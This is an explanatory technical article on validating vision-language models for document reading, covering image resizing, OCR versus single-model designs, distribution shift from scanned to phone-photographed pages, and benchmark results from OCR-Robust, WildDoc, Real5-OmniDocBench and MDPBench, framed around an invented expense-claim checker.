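# Validating vision-language systems across input modalities and under distribution shift

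## How a vision-language system works and what validating it means

A vision-language system uses an image and a text together to produce an answer, usually in words. The image might be a scanned page, a chart or an X-ray, and the text is usually a question or an instruction. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that it works well enough for a stated use. This is harder with two inputs than with one, because the system can give the right answer while ignoring the image or the text, and an overall score will not show that this happened.

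In an invented example, a company uses a vision-language system to check expense claims. An employee submits an image of a receipt and types a claim, such as "client dinner, 48.50", and the system answers whether the typed amount matches the amount on the receipt. The company tested the system on receipts that its accounts office had scanned on a flatbed scanner, and it liked the results. It later let employees send phone photographs instead but did not repeat the test.

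### From receipt to answer

Software usually shrinks the image of a receipt before a model processes it. Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation on image input for its Claude models, gives two limits: one on the image's longer side, and one on the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches needed to cover it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit for standard models, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches and the limit is 1,568, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels. Ten-point type goes from about 18 pixels high to between 15 and 16. A clean scan is still readable at that size, but a receipt that fills only a third of a photograph has fewer pixels to lose, especially in details as small as a decimal point.

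By default, oversized images are shrunk without notice. Anthropic warns that a new image source, or a switch to a model with different limits, can cause unnoticed shrinking in a pipeline that had avoided it. The phone is a new image source for the expense checker. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them.

The encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Most current encoders are transformers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in a transformer, the vector for one patch also includes information from the others. Some systems first cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that patches in different tiles then cannot share information during encoding. If the word "Total" is in one tile and the amount is in the next, the language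 model has to connect them because the encoder cannot.

Many systems then reduce the number of vectors to save computation later. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, an 896-by-896-pixel image yields 4,096 patches, and averaging reduces these to 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each remaining vector represents an area 56 pixels square, large enough to contain a small printed price. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a gentler method that joins the vectors of each two-by-two block end to end, and calls the fourfold reduction "nearly free because adjacent patches are highly redundant". This is the judgement of the people building the system, and it is more plausible for a blank margin than for a column of digits.

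A small network called the connector converts the result into vectors of the kind that the language model takes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here ψ is the encoder applied to the image x, CONN is the connector, and φ turns the text σ into vectors. FLAT joins the two sequences end to end, and LM, the language model, takes the combined sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

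Li and colleagues also tried to measure what the connector loses. They found the images most similar to a given image, judged by the encoder's vectors, and checked whether the same images were still the most similar after the connector. Roughly half of these neighbours changed in two of three open models, and nearly 90% changed in the third, Qwen2.5-VL. These changes don't necessarily mean the connector lost information. When the researchers used the vectors to find pictures of the same bird species, the connector made results worse in the first two models but better in Qwen2.5-VL, where the top result was correct 4.23% of the time before the connector and 10.65% after it. For their other measurement, which is more informative for documents, they trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, patch by patch. The patches it reconstructed poorly helped predict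 which questions the models would get wrong.

Even if the information reaches the language model intact, it may have no effect on the answer.

### The two-stage design

The alternative is to use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the text in the image into characters, then have a language model reason from only those characters and the claim. In the traditional OCR arrangement that *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes, one model finds the elements on the page, software crops and straightens them, and other models recognize what each contains. Some pipelines now call the same large language model to both find and read the elements, which makes them less distinct from the one-model design.

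An auditor can inspect the intermediate text, which is an advantage, but the language model never receives anything that OCR leaves out. A line through a cancelled item is lost, and so may be the alignment that shows which figure belongs to "Total". *Qianfan-OCR* (2026), which presents a one-model system and so is not a neutral source, calls this an "irreversible loss of visual context". *CC-OCR V2* (2026) notes that later stages also inherit OCR's mistakes, because they work mainly on the recognized text. If OCR returns 43.50 for 48.50, the language model has nothing to check it against. Some variants also pass on the position of each word, which helps with alignment, but *GutenOCR* (2026) observes that they still assume OCR got the text and positions right.

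The one-model design is not necessarily the safer choice. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that general vision-language models performed much worse than conventional OCR on historical documents. The best pipeline built on a general model reached a character accuracy of about 48%, and another inserted more wrong characters on one class of documents than the reference text contained in total. Marker, a tool built for document parsing (converting page images into structured text), performed best by a wide margin.

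Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, compared the two designs within the same models. They rendered grade-school arithmetic problems as images and had each model either answer directly from the image or transcribe it first and answer from the transcript. Transcribing first raised the accuracy of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 42.53% to 87.87%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.51% to 68.16%. On programming tasks, several models scored zero from their transcripts, probably because transcription drops the indentation that code depends on. Across models and tasks, word error rate in the transcripts correlated only weakly (0.238) with accuracy when answering from the image. Sun and colleagues suggest that a few critical characters matter more than average transcription accuracy. A receipt transcript with 99% of its characters right is useless to the expense checker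 if the error is in the total.

### Why good parts can make a bad system

Testing the image side on images and the language model on typed amounts would not be enough for the company to approve the checker, because a system can do well on both tests and still fail most problems that combine them. Qwen3-VL-8B, another small open model, did so on the same arithmetic problems. It solved 93.56% of them as typed text and 94.77% from its own transcripts, so it could evidently read the images. Given the image with a typed instruction, which is how most people would use it, it solved only 39.58%.

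Sun and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to reduced effort. With image input, models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and left out the working. The effect of image input varies, however. InternVL3.5-8B scored about 95% with either input. On questions about scientific articles, Qwen3-VL-8B did much better from images of the pages (76.25%) than from the extracted text (53.27%). *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaced words in questions with pictures, reports that accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one replacement and by around 20 with more, but by much less when the picture showed the word itself. Accuracy may therefore fall less with document images than with photographs of objects. A tester could not have predicted any of these results from scores on the system's separate parts.

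*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports that full vision-language systems can do far worse than their own image encoders. One of its tasks marks a point in a picture and asks which of four points in a second picture corresponds to it. Comparing the vectors of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. A full system built on DINOv2 was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of six tasks but did not produce the best full system on any of them. Fu and colleagues could still recover the needed information after the connector and through most of the language model, and further training of the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector.

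The main experiments have two limitations. They used older open models with an encoder that stayed fixed during training, and a hand-built comparison of vectors is an easier way to get the answer than a question in words. But Fu and colleagues saw the same drop in three models whose encoders had been trained for the purpose, and *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test. Models did much better on shapes that have names than on shapes that have none, though their internal vectors held enough information for both.

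Component tests can also underestimate how well the whole system works. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the image vectors in three systems and found that the language model could largely compensate, so a mediocre encoder doesn't prove that the system is mediocre. Component tests are still useful for locating a fault once the whole system has failed. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, use them this way by comparing the final answer with what simple classifiers can extract after the encoder, after the connector and at the language model's output.

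### Modality, shift, shortcut and interaction

A modality is a kind of input, here image or text. The words printed on a receipt belong to the image modality because the system receives them as pixels, while the typed claim belongs to the text modality.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. Research papers usually define it relative to the training data, but a company that buys a model rarely knows what that data was, while it does know its own test set. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two cases. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In semantic shift, the relation between input and answer changes. The move from scanner to phone is covariate shift because the picture changes but the dinner still cost 48.50.

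With two modalities, a shift can occur in more places. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a shift in the images, a shift in the texts, and a joint shift in which both change and their relationship may change too. In its trials on LLaVA models, with GPT-4 as the judge, answers got worse as shifts became more severe, and were worst when both inputs shifted. For validation, it helps to reserve "joint shift" for a change in how images and texts are paired, because that change can occur while each input looks normal on its own. Suppose an update to the expense app starts attaching each claim to the previous receipt. The receipts and claims would still look ordinary, so monitoring either stream separately would not reveal the problem, even though the share of true mismatches would jump from a few percent to nearly all.

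A shortcut is a cue that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Tamang and colleagues describe classifiers that learn such cues in training and then fail on data without them. If most false claims in the company's test set were round numbers, a system could score well by flagging round numbers without using the receipt. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) shows that many models gave the same answer to a visual illusion even after an edit to the picture had reversed the correct answer. Their high scores on the unedited pictures therefore depended heavily on memory or language habits.

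Interaction is the part of a system's performance that depends on image and text together and is not the sum of their separate effects. The expense checker should be nearly all interaction. A receipt for 48.50 says nothing about whether the claim matches, and neither does a claim for 48.50. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, put a related idea into a formula, splitting the information that image and text carry about the answer into four parts:

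I = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is information that both inputs carry, U_V is in the image alone, U_L is in the text alone, and S, for synergy, is available only from the two together. In a balanced test set for the checker, S would be almost the whole sum. Inside two LLaVA models, Wu and colleagues measured S at under 2% by the final layer and U_L at about 82%. These figures describe the vectors at the text positions late in the network. By then, according to Wu and colleagues, the model has already translated image information into those vectors, so the figures don't show that the models hardly used the picture. Validation requires measuring how the two inputs interact in the model's answers, which a tester can do without examining the model's internals.

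### Validation for a use, and ranking on a benchmark

A benchmark ranking compares models on a shared set of tasks. Validation tests whether a particular system, in a particular configuration, is good enough for a particular job, and the models in the ranking may all fail. Validation also has to weight errors by their consequences. For a system that checks employees' claims, paying a false claim is a different mistake from annoying an honest employee, but a single accuracy figure treats the two as equal.

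The tasks may also not match the job. *CC-OCR V2* finds that existing document benchmarks overlap heavily and cover complete working processes poorly. Model rankings can also depend on details that have little to do with the job. In the arithmetic test of Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.92% and InternVL3-8B scored 42.53% when the instruction was part of the picture. When the instruction was given as text alongside the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 4.47% and InternVL3-8B scored 49.51%. Some of Qwen's drop may come from badly formatted answers, which image input made more common, but these would still be a problem for a company whose software needs a usable answer. Changing only the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst.

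A model can process the same image differently depending on its settings. OpenAI lets customers choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" reduces a 2,048-pixel square to 1,600 pixels on each side, and "original" keeps that square at full size. GPT-6 Astra defaults to "original", while the older GPT-5.4 defaults to "high". A company that relied on the defaults and moved its expense checker from one model to the other would also change the resolution at which the model receives large receipts.

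## What a phone camera changes, and how well simulation reproduces it

A flatbed scanner holds the page flat at a fixed distance from the sensor and lights it evenly with its own lamp. An employee who photographs a receipt on a restaurant table does none of this, so the photograph differs from a scan in shape, light and sharpness. Each difference tends to degrade a different part of the document's image.

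### The shape of the page

If the phone is not parallel to the page, the far edge comes out smaller than the near edge, and parallel lines of text converge. The letters are usually still legible, but software that looks for text in upright rectangles will catch parts of two lines in one box and may then put words in the wrong order. Tables are more vulnerable than paragraphs because a row only makes sense if its cells stay together. On a tilted receipt, for example, a system can match one item with another item's price. Tilt also changes the apparent heights of bars in a chart, so a system that compares heights directly will get the values wrong.

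For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed the pages of a standard test set and captured them under different conditions. PP-StructureV3, a pipeline of separate layout and recognition models, scored 79.06 out of 100 on tables in scans and 25.27 on tables in tilted photographs.

Near the spine of a book or on a curled receipt, the paper's curve bends the lines of text, so a straight box drifts from one line into the next. Between scans and warped pages, the table score of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a small document parser, fell from 94.12 to 90.66, while that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general vision-language model, rose slightly, from 85.19 to 85.95. The parser was still the more accurate of the two. Cui and colleagues, whose team at Baidu made the parser, write that curved paper often damaged table structure more in general models than in theirs, but their scores don't support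 this for the two large general models whose results they break down. The pipeline tools again had the heavy losses.

A crease bends the page slightly and adds a line of shadow. It may affect only a few characters, which hardly changes an average score but can still matter. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives an example in which the parser MinerU2.5-Pro left out the word "Hazelnut" when reading a creased menu photographed at an angle. The parser had read the word correctly on the clean page and on a simulated version.

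In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate geometry from other effects by running photographs through commercial software that flattens the page. They measured edit distance, the share of characters that must change to correct the output. For DeepSeek-OCR on English pages, it rose from 13.4% on the originals to 54.4% on the photographs, then fell to 22.1% after flattening. Geometry would then account for nearly four-fifths of the loss, and Du and colleagues attribute the rest to effects such as blur and uneven light. This may overstate the role of geometry because the flattening tool, according to its web address, also crops and enhances images, so it may have corrected more than the page's shape. Also, 981 of the 1,381 photographs were simulated.

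A scanner also captures only the page. The photographs in *MDPBench* (2026) include desks, floors and other text in the background. If a second receipt is on the table, the expense checker may find two totals.

### Light, focus and screens

Uneven light reduces the contrast between ink and paper in some parts of the page. Ink in bright light can be as bright as paper in shadow, and then no single brightness threshold separates the two across the page. Faint characters disappear first, and a colour cast can make it hard to match the lines of a chart to its legend. Cui and colleagues report that pipeline tools often mistook reflections for boundaries between parts of the page, which breaks up blocks of text and disturbs the reading order.

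Strong glare is worse than shadow because it can saturate the sensor. The saturated pixels are white, and no later processing can recover the digits underneath, so the system can only leave a gap or guess.

Poor focus spreads each point of the page into a small disc, and a moving hand spreads it into a line. Both remove small details first, such as a decimal point, a minus sign or the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Sideways movement smears vertical strokes but leaves horizontal table lines fairly sharp. On a tilted page, blur can vary with depth, so the near half of a table can be sharp while the far half is unreadable. *WeVisDoc* (2026), which describes a document parser and its training data, includes this kind of blur.

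Moiré appears when someone photographs a screen, for example to submit an invoice that arrived by email. The screen is a grid of coloured dots and the camera's sensor is another grid. Where the two grids nearly line up, the photograph shows bands and coloured edges that were not on the screen. These can cut through thin strokes and table lines, and change the colours in a chart. Screens also add reflections and variations in brightness, as *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) notes.

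### Pixels, processing and compression

A phone photograph usually has fewer pixels per character than a scan. Under the Anthropic limits for standard models described earlier, ten-point type on a scanned A4 page is 15 to 16 pixels high after resizing. The service would shrink a 3:4 phone photograph to about 950 by 1,270 pixels. If the page fills two-thirds of the photograph's height, the same type is about 10 pixels high. Small print and the marks inside formulas are affected most.

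The phone alters the image before anyone sees it. Noise reduction can remove a faint dot along with the noise, and sharpening can put pale outlines around letters. Cui and colleagues used phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO because processing, sensor noise and lens distortion differ between devices. If the company tested its expense checker with one phone, the test would cover only that phone's version of these effects.

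JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each. It usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so a thin coloured line in a chart loses more detail than black text. Messaging apps often shrink a picture before compressing it again. If shrinking leaves text 10 pixels high, one block can contain most of a digit.

### OCR-Robust, a test built on simulated damage

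Simulation uses software to alter the pixels of a clean image instead of printing it and photographing it with a phone. The correct answers for the clean image still apply, so they can be reused, and a tester can isolate one kind of damage and increase it step by step.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, a benchmark built this way. Each of its 812 samples pairs an image with a question. Of these, 482 cover documents, receipts, handwriting, text in street scenes and similar material, and 330 cover charts, geometry diagrams and tables.

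To choose the damage, Cheng and colleagues tried 18 candidates on six models with 100 questions. They looked for damage that lowered accuracy, separated the models from one another and got steadily worse as its strength increased. They kept five kinds:

- glass blur, as if through textured glass
- motion blur
- elastic deformation, which stretches parts of the picture
- colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers apart
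- snow

Each comes in three strengths, for 15 conditions in total. They tested 18 systems: 16 vision-language models and two pipelines that run OCR and then a language model.

The benchmark measures retention, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. If A is the clean accuracy in percent and Aᵢ the accuracy under condition i, its three measures are:

Average retention (RCR) = mean of min(Aᵢ / A, 1) over all conditions

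Worst-case retention (WCR) = lowest Aᵢ / A

Combined index (CRI) = ∛(A/100 × RCR × WCR)

The cap of 1 in the first formula stops a chance improvement under one condition from cancelling a loss under another.

Suppose the expense checker is right 80% of the time on clean images, 76% under each of 14 conditions and 40% under strong motion blur. Its average retention is high, at (14 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 15 = 0.92, but its worst-case retention is 0.50, so its index is ∛(0.80 × 0.92 × 0.50) = 0.72. A rival checker that is right 80% of the time on clean images and 73.6% under all 15 conditions has the same average retention, but its worst-case retention is 0.92 and its index is 0.88. The company would want to know which checker it was buying, because employees' shaky hands can cause motion blur.

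Worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on the first group, which includes documents and scene text, but 0.676 on the second, which includes charts, geometry diagrams and tables. Colour shift was one of the main causes, and at its strongest, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on the second group. Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts and diagrams depend more on fine visual cues. Image size may also contribute, because the benchmark moves the colour layers by 3 to 5 pixels regardless of the size of the image or its lettering. The same shift would have done more damage to the charts if their images were smaller than those in the first group.

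Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy on the second group, at 78.18% against 71.52% for Gemini-3-Flash, but its worst-case retention was only 0.624 against 0.860. Under their worst conditions, the two were right about 49% and 62% of the time. A system can also have high retention but low accuracy. A pipeline of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and GPT-5.1 had an average retention of 0.982 on this group, but it was right on only 26.36% of clean images. The combined index penalizes both failures without showing which one occurred, so a buyer should look at the three components separately.

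### What the benchmark leaves out

Cheng and colleagues say they "do not aim to simulate real-world image degradation", and the types of damage they chose are consistent with that. The table shows some of their pilot results. Relative loss is the average share of clean accuracy that the models lost, and separability is the average difference in retention between pairs of models.

| Simulated damage | Relative loss | Separability | Kept |
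|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | No |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | Yes |
| Elastic deformation | 0.310 | 0.211 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | Yes |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | Yes |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | Yes |
| Glare | 0.116 | 0.165 | No |
| Moiré | 0.047 | 0.131 | No |

The benchmark includes snow, although few people photograph invoices in it, and leaves out glare and moiré, which did less damage and separated the models less well. It also includes colour shift, partly to represent damage to colour, even though colour shift has the lowest separability in the table. It excludes pixelation because pixelation made the characters unrecognizable.

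This is a reasonable way to choose conditions for comparing models, but not for validating one. Image damage that lowers every model's performance equally doesn't help rank them, but a company that receives such images every day needs to know how large the drop is.

The small loss from moiré may also reflect the simulation, which lays a regular wave pattern over the image, more than the effect of real screens. When Cui and colleagues photographed real screens, the table score of PP-StructureV3 fell from 79.06 to 47.82, although the overall score of Gemini 3 Pro fell by less than a point. These results don't contradict the pilot, because the systems and task were different, but they mean a tester can't dismiss moiré based on the pilot alone.

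Equal strength is also hard to define, because two images can look equally damaged but differ greatly in how readable they are. In the pilot, Cheng and colleagues adjusted each kind of damage until the altered images were equally far from the originals, as measured by a neural network that estimates visual similarity. At these settings, the models lost 46% of their accuracy to pixelation and 2% to frost.

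OCR-Robust applies one kind of damage at a time, while a real photograph may be tilted, dim and blurred at once. In a small trial with GPT-5.1 on the first group of questions, combining pixelation with snow lowered accuracy by 12.66 points, 1.91 times the sum of their separate effects. Combining pixelation with elastic deformation lowered it by 1.87 points, 0.69 times the sum. The second drop is only about nine questions out of 482, so its exact ratio means little, but the first is large enough to show that separate tests can miss a serious combination. The benchmark also saves its images in a lossless format, so it doesn't reproduce the compression that phone photographs undergo. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions without the image, and blurring the image need not affect those answers.

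Other simulations range from crude to careful. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) applies the same Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, to all 4,013 of its images to imitate mobile and aerial cameras. A blur that wide would wipe out type 10 pixels high but leave a large shop sign readable. *WeVisDoc* applies effects in the order an image would pick them up, from paper and ink, through a copier or screen, to the camera. The order matters because a lens blurs the page before the sensor adds noise. A program that adds noise before blurring smooths the noise away, which a lens cannot do. *WeVisDoc* also limits how strong the damage can be, based on the size of the symbols and the width of the table lines.

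### Simulated and real damage on the same pages

Even careful simulation can underestimate the loss. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduces PureDocBench, which includes a clean version, a simulated capture and a real capture of each of its 1,475 pages. Across 58 models, scores fell by an average of 3.34 points on the simulated captures and 11.61 on the real ones. The 4-billion-parameter version of WeVisDoc, whose developers had carefully modelled the physical path, lost 1.60 points on the simulated captures and 10.45 on the real ones.

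We can't tell from this comparison whether the simulated effects were unrealistic or just too mild. The two sets don't contain the same damage in the same amounts, and human reviewers found 83 of the real images very difficult to read. But a tester who had used only the simulated pages would have missed about 70% of the average loss.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports that simulated scans underestimated the damage done by real ones. The same vision-language reader scored 0.825 on born-digital pages and 0.756 on simulated scans of them, but answered only 17.6% of questions correctly on the real scans in the final test. That test used different documents, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the simulation. The researchers also measured the share of very common words, such as "the" and "of", in the OCR output. This share falls as OCR produces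 more nonsense. It was 0.349 for the original pages, 0.237 for a typical simulated scan and 0.153 for the real scans. By that rough measure, the simulation reproduced a little over half of the damage.

Multiplying a simulated loss by about 3.5, the ratio of the two PureDocBench averages, can badly misestimate the real loss for an individual model. The real loss was 2.3 times the simulated one for TeleOCR and 6.5 times for the larger WeVisDoc model. It can also change with a new version of a model. It was 7.84 points for OvisOCR3, according to the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), and 15.04 for its predecessor. The method fails entirely for Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 0.20 points higher on the simulated pages than on the clean ones but lost 6.29 points on the real ones.

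## Photographing the same pages: what matched document tests found

A tester can measure how much photographing a page lowers a system's score by using pages whose correct answers are already known. The usual method is to take pages from an existing test set, print them or show them on a screen, and photograph them under set conditions. As with simulated damage, the original questions and answers still apply. If a system scores 90 on the clean pages and 70 on the photographs, the 20-point drop comes from printing, capture and the phone's image processing.

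The clean page and its photograph form a matched pair. The company with the expense checker could easily make such pairs by photographing the paper receipts behind the original scans, if its accounts office kept them. Comparing last year's scans with this month's photographs would be even easier, but the results would be hard to interpret because this month's receipts may also come from different restaurants or show different currencies.

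A matched comparison can still mislead if some photographs are too poor for anyone to read, if the clean and photographed sets don't contain the same pages in the same proportions, or if the system ran with different settings on each set. The published tests vary in how well they handle these problems.

### Questions about photographed pages

For *WildDoc*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) printed pages from three existing test sets: DocVQA (scanned documents), ChartQA (charts) and TableVQA-Bench (tables). Participants photographed each page four times with any camera they chose, under set combinations of location, lighting, camera angle, damage to the paper and effects such as shadow or blur. The benchmark contains over 12,000 images.

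Inspectors reviewed every image twice, first for missing parts and departures from the planned set-up, then to check that someone could still answer the questions from the photograph. Images that failed were retaken. On an automatic measure of image quality that runs from 0 to 4, the DocVQA originals scored 3.40 and the photographs 1.57. People were still almost as accurate with the photographs, answering 97.2% of 1,000 DocVQA questions correctly, compared with 98.1% from the originals.

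The models did much worse on the photographs than on the originals. Each table cell gives the score on the originals, then the score on the photographs. The DocVQA figures are similarity scores, which give partial credit for near misses, and the others are plain accuracy.

| Model | Released | DocVQA | ChartQA | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 2025 | 96.9 → 77.3 | 89.1 → 79.5 | 82.6 → 64.6 |
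| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 95.5 → 80.3 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 83.2 → 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 92.4 → 81.0 | 81.3 → 30.6 | 80.0 → 67.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 2024 | 95.4 → 69.5 | 88.3 → 43.8 | 76.8 → 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 91.5 → 63.2 | 86.7 → 30.3 | 75.7 → 54.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 95.4 → 54.3 | 90.8 → 37.1 | 82.1 → 45.1 |

InternVL2.5-78B-MPO and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 95.4 on the original DocVQA pages, but their scores were 15.2 points apart on photographs of the same pages. A buyer comparing only the original scores would have missed this difference.

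The chart results need more caution. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on photographed documents and tables, yet it answered fewer than a third of the chart questions correctly. Wang and colleagues ran their human check only on DocVQA, so we don't know how well people could read the photographed charts, though Doubao-1.5-pro answered 79.5% of the chart questions correctly. Doubao's first place in the overall average depends on that score, since it came fourth on photographed documents and third on photographed tables. ByteDance makes Doubao and employs most of the WildDoc researchers. The high chart score may only mean that ByteDance trained Doubao on more photographed charts, but an outside team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

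Wang and colleagues also broke down the losses by capture condition. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 8.3 points and GPT-4o lost 9.1 on photographs of screens, compared with 21.1 and 34.1 on photographs of wrinkled paper. Each photograph of a wrinkled page also had its own lighting and camera angle, so these figures don't isolate the effect of wrinkles. A tester could isolate that effect by photographing a page flat, crumpling it, and photographing it again from the same position.

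### Four captures of the same page

Taking several photographs of each page can show whether a system keeps failing on the same questions. WildDoc's consistency score is the share of questions that a system answers correctly on all four photographs of a page. Doubao-1.5-pro had the highest average consistency score, 55.0, compared with its average of 73.7 on single photographs.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a system is right on a share p of single photographs, and its errors on different photographs of a page are independent, it will be right on all four with probability

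p × p × p × p = p⁴

The next table compares this prediction with the actual consistency scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Questions | Single photographs | All four, if errors were independent | All four, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 80.3 | 42 | 63.1 |
| ChartQA | 66.5 | 20 | 45.5 |
| TableVQA | 64.8 | 18 | 40.4 |

The actual consistency scores are more than 20 points higher in every row than independent errors would produce, so the errors cluster on particular questions. The DocVQA row is the least certain because 80.3 is a similarity score, and the share of correct answers may be different. That share would have to be about 89% for independent errors to produce a consistency score of 63.1. The chart and table rows don't have this problem.

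Some questions are hard whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed 10.5% of the chart questions even on the clean originals. If it missed all of these on every photograph, and its other errors were independent across photographs, it would answer only about 27% of the questions correctly on all four photographs. It actually answered 45.5% correctly on all four, so photographing the pages must make some questions much harder than others. Small print is one likely cause.

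For the expense checker, this limits the value of asking an employee to take another photograph. A retake will fix an error caused by a stray reflection, but if the total is printed in tiny grey type, the retake will probably fail too. The company should test retakes directly instead of assuming each one has the same chance of success as the first.

The consistency score can also reverse a ranking. On photographed DocVQA pages, GLM-4V-9B (2024) scored 66.5 and InternVL2.5-78B-MPO scored 69.5, but GLM-4V-9B had the higher consistency score, 50.3 to 42.8. It was slightly worse on a typical photograph but depended less on how the page was photographed, so it might be the better choice for a company whose employees hold their phones differently.

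The score depends on the number of captures, because each extra photograph gives the system another chance to fail, so testers can't compare a score from four captures with one from three. The score also treats a question answered correctly on three of four captures the same as one never answered correctly, so it helps to report how many questions the system got right on only some captures and how many on none. Four photographs of one page are not four independent test cases, which matters for the confidence intervals discussed in a later section.

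### Transcribing whole pages

Several other matched tests ask for a transcription of the page instead of answers to questions. They build on the scoring of OmniDocBench, a public test of document parsing, which combines three measures:

Overall = (100 × (1 − E) + T + F) / 3

E is the edit distance between the model's text and the correct text. T compares the structure and contents of tables with the correct version, and F compares the symbols in formulas after rendering. T and F run from 0 to 100. Each measure counts for a third of the score, but formulas are irrelevant to a company that only processes receipts, so it should look at E and T separately.

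For Real5-OmniDocBench ("Real5"), Cui and colleagues captured all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench in five ways: as scans, on warped paper, from screens, in difficult light and at an angle. They first checked that they could reproduce the published clean-page scores of the models that OmniDocBench officially lists. Without this check, a misconfigured model could be mistaken for a fragile one. They also inspected the whole set three times and retook unreadable images.

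Gemini 3 Pro (2025) scored about the same in every condition, with 89.47 on scans, 88.90 on warped pages and a low of 88.86. DeepSeek-OCR 2, a document parser from January 2026, matched it on scans at 89.59 but fell to 61.28 on pages photographed at an angle. The tie in WildDoc also disappeared when pages were photographed with a phone.

*MDPBench* found a larger loss for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark covers 850 pages in 17 languages, each photographed twice indoors and once outdoors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.4 on the digital pages and 85.1 on the photographs. Three other general models scored between 85.0 and 85.6 on the digital pages, but on the photographs Kimi K2.5 (2026) scored 75.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) scored 69.3 and GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 63.0.

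The table compares how much the scores of six systems tested by both teams dropped. For Real5, it gives the drop from scans to the worst of the other four conditions. For MDPBench, it gives the drop from digital pages to photographs.

| System | Released | Real5 | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 90.4 → 85.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 89.7 → 88.4 | 85.0 → 75.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 2026 | 93.4 → 91.3 | 87.4 → 75.2 |
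| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 84.4 → 75.0 | 85.6 → 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 2025 | 86.2 → 63.0 | 80.7 → 42.2 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 2025 | 84.7 → 38.0 | 56.2 → 41.7 |

The first five systems rank in the same order of loss on both benchmarks, although the losses are much larger on MDPBench. PP-StructureV3 is an exception because it read some MDPBench languages so poorly, even on clean pages, that photographs couldn't lower its score much. It scored 1.0 on Arabic and 7.7 on Hindi, counting digital pages and photographs together.

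There are several possible reasons for the larger losses on MDPBench. Its photographs include upside-down pages, while Cui and colleagues turned theirs upright. MDPBench also starts from digital files, whereas Real5 starts from scans, some of them slanted, stapled or degraded by repeated printing and scanning, so Real5's baseline already includes part of the damage. The languages differ, and so does the scoring, because MDPBench scores each page before averaging. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The expense company should at least find out whether its app turns sideways photographs upright.

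MDPBench also has a weakness in its reference answers. Existing models, mainly dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3-VL, drafted them, and people then corrected the drafts. The two best open models in the results, dots.mocr and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, are successors of dots.ocr and PaddleOCR-VL, so errors left in the drafts could raise their scores. Matching should make the effect on the loss from photography smaller, because the digital pages and the photographs share the same reference answers.

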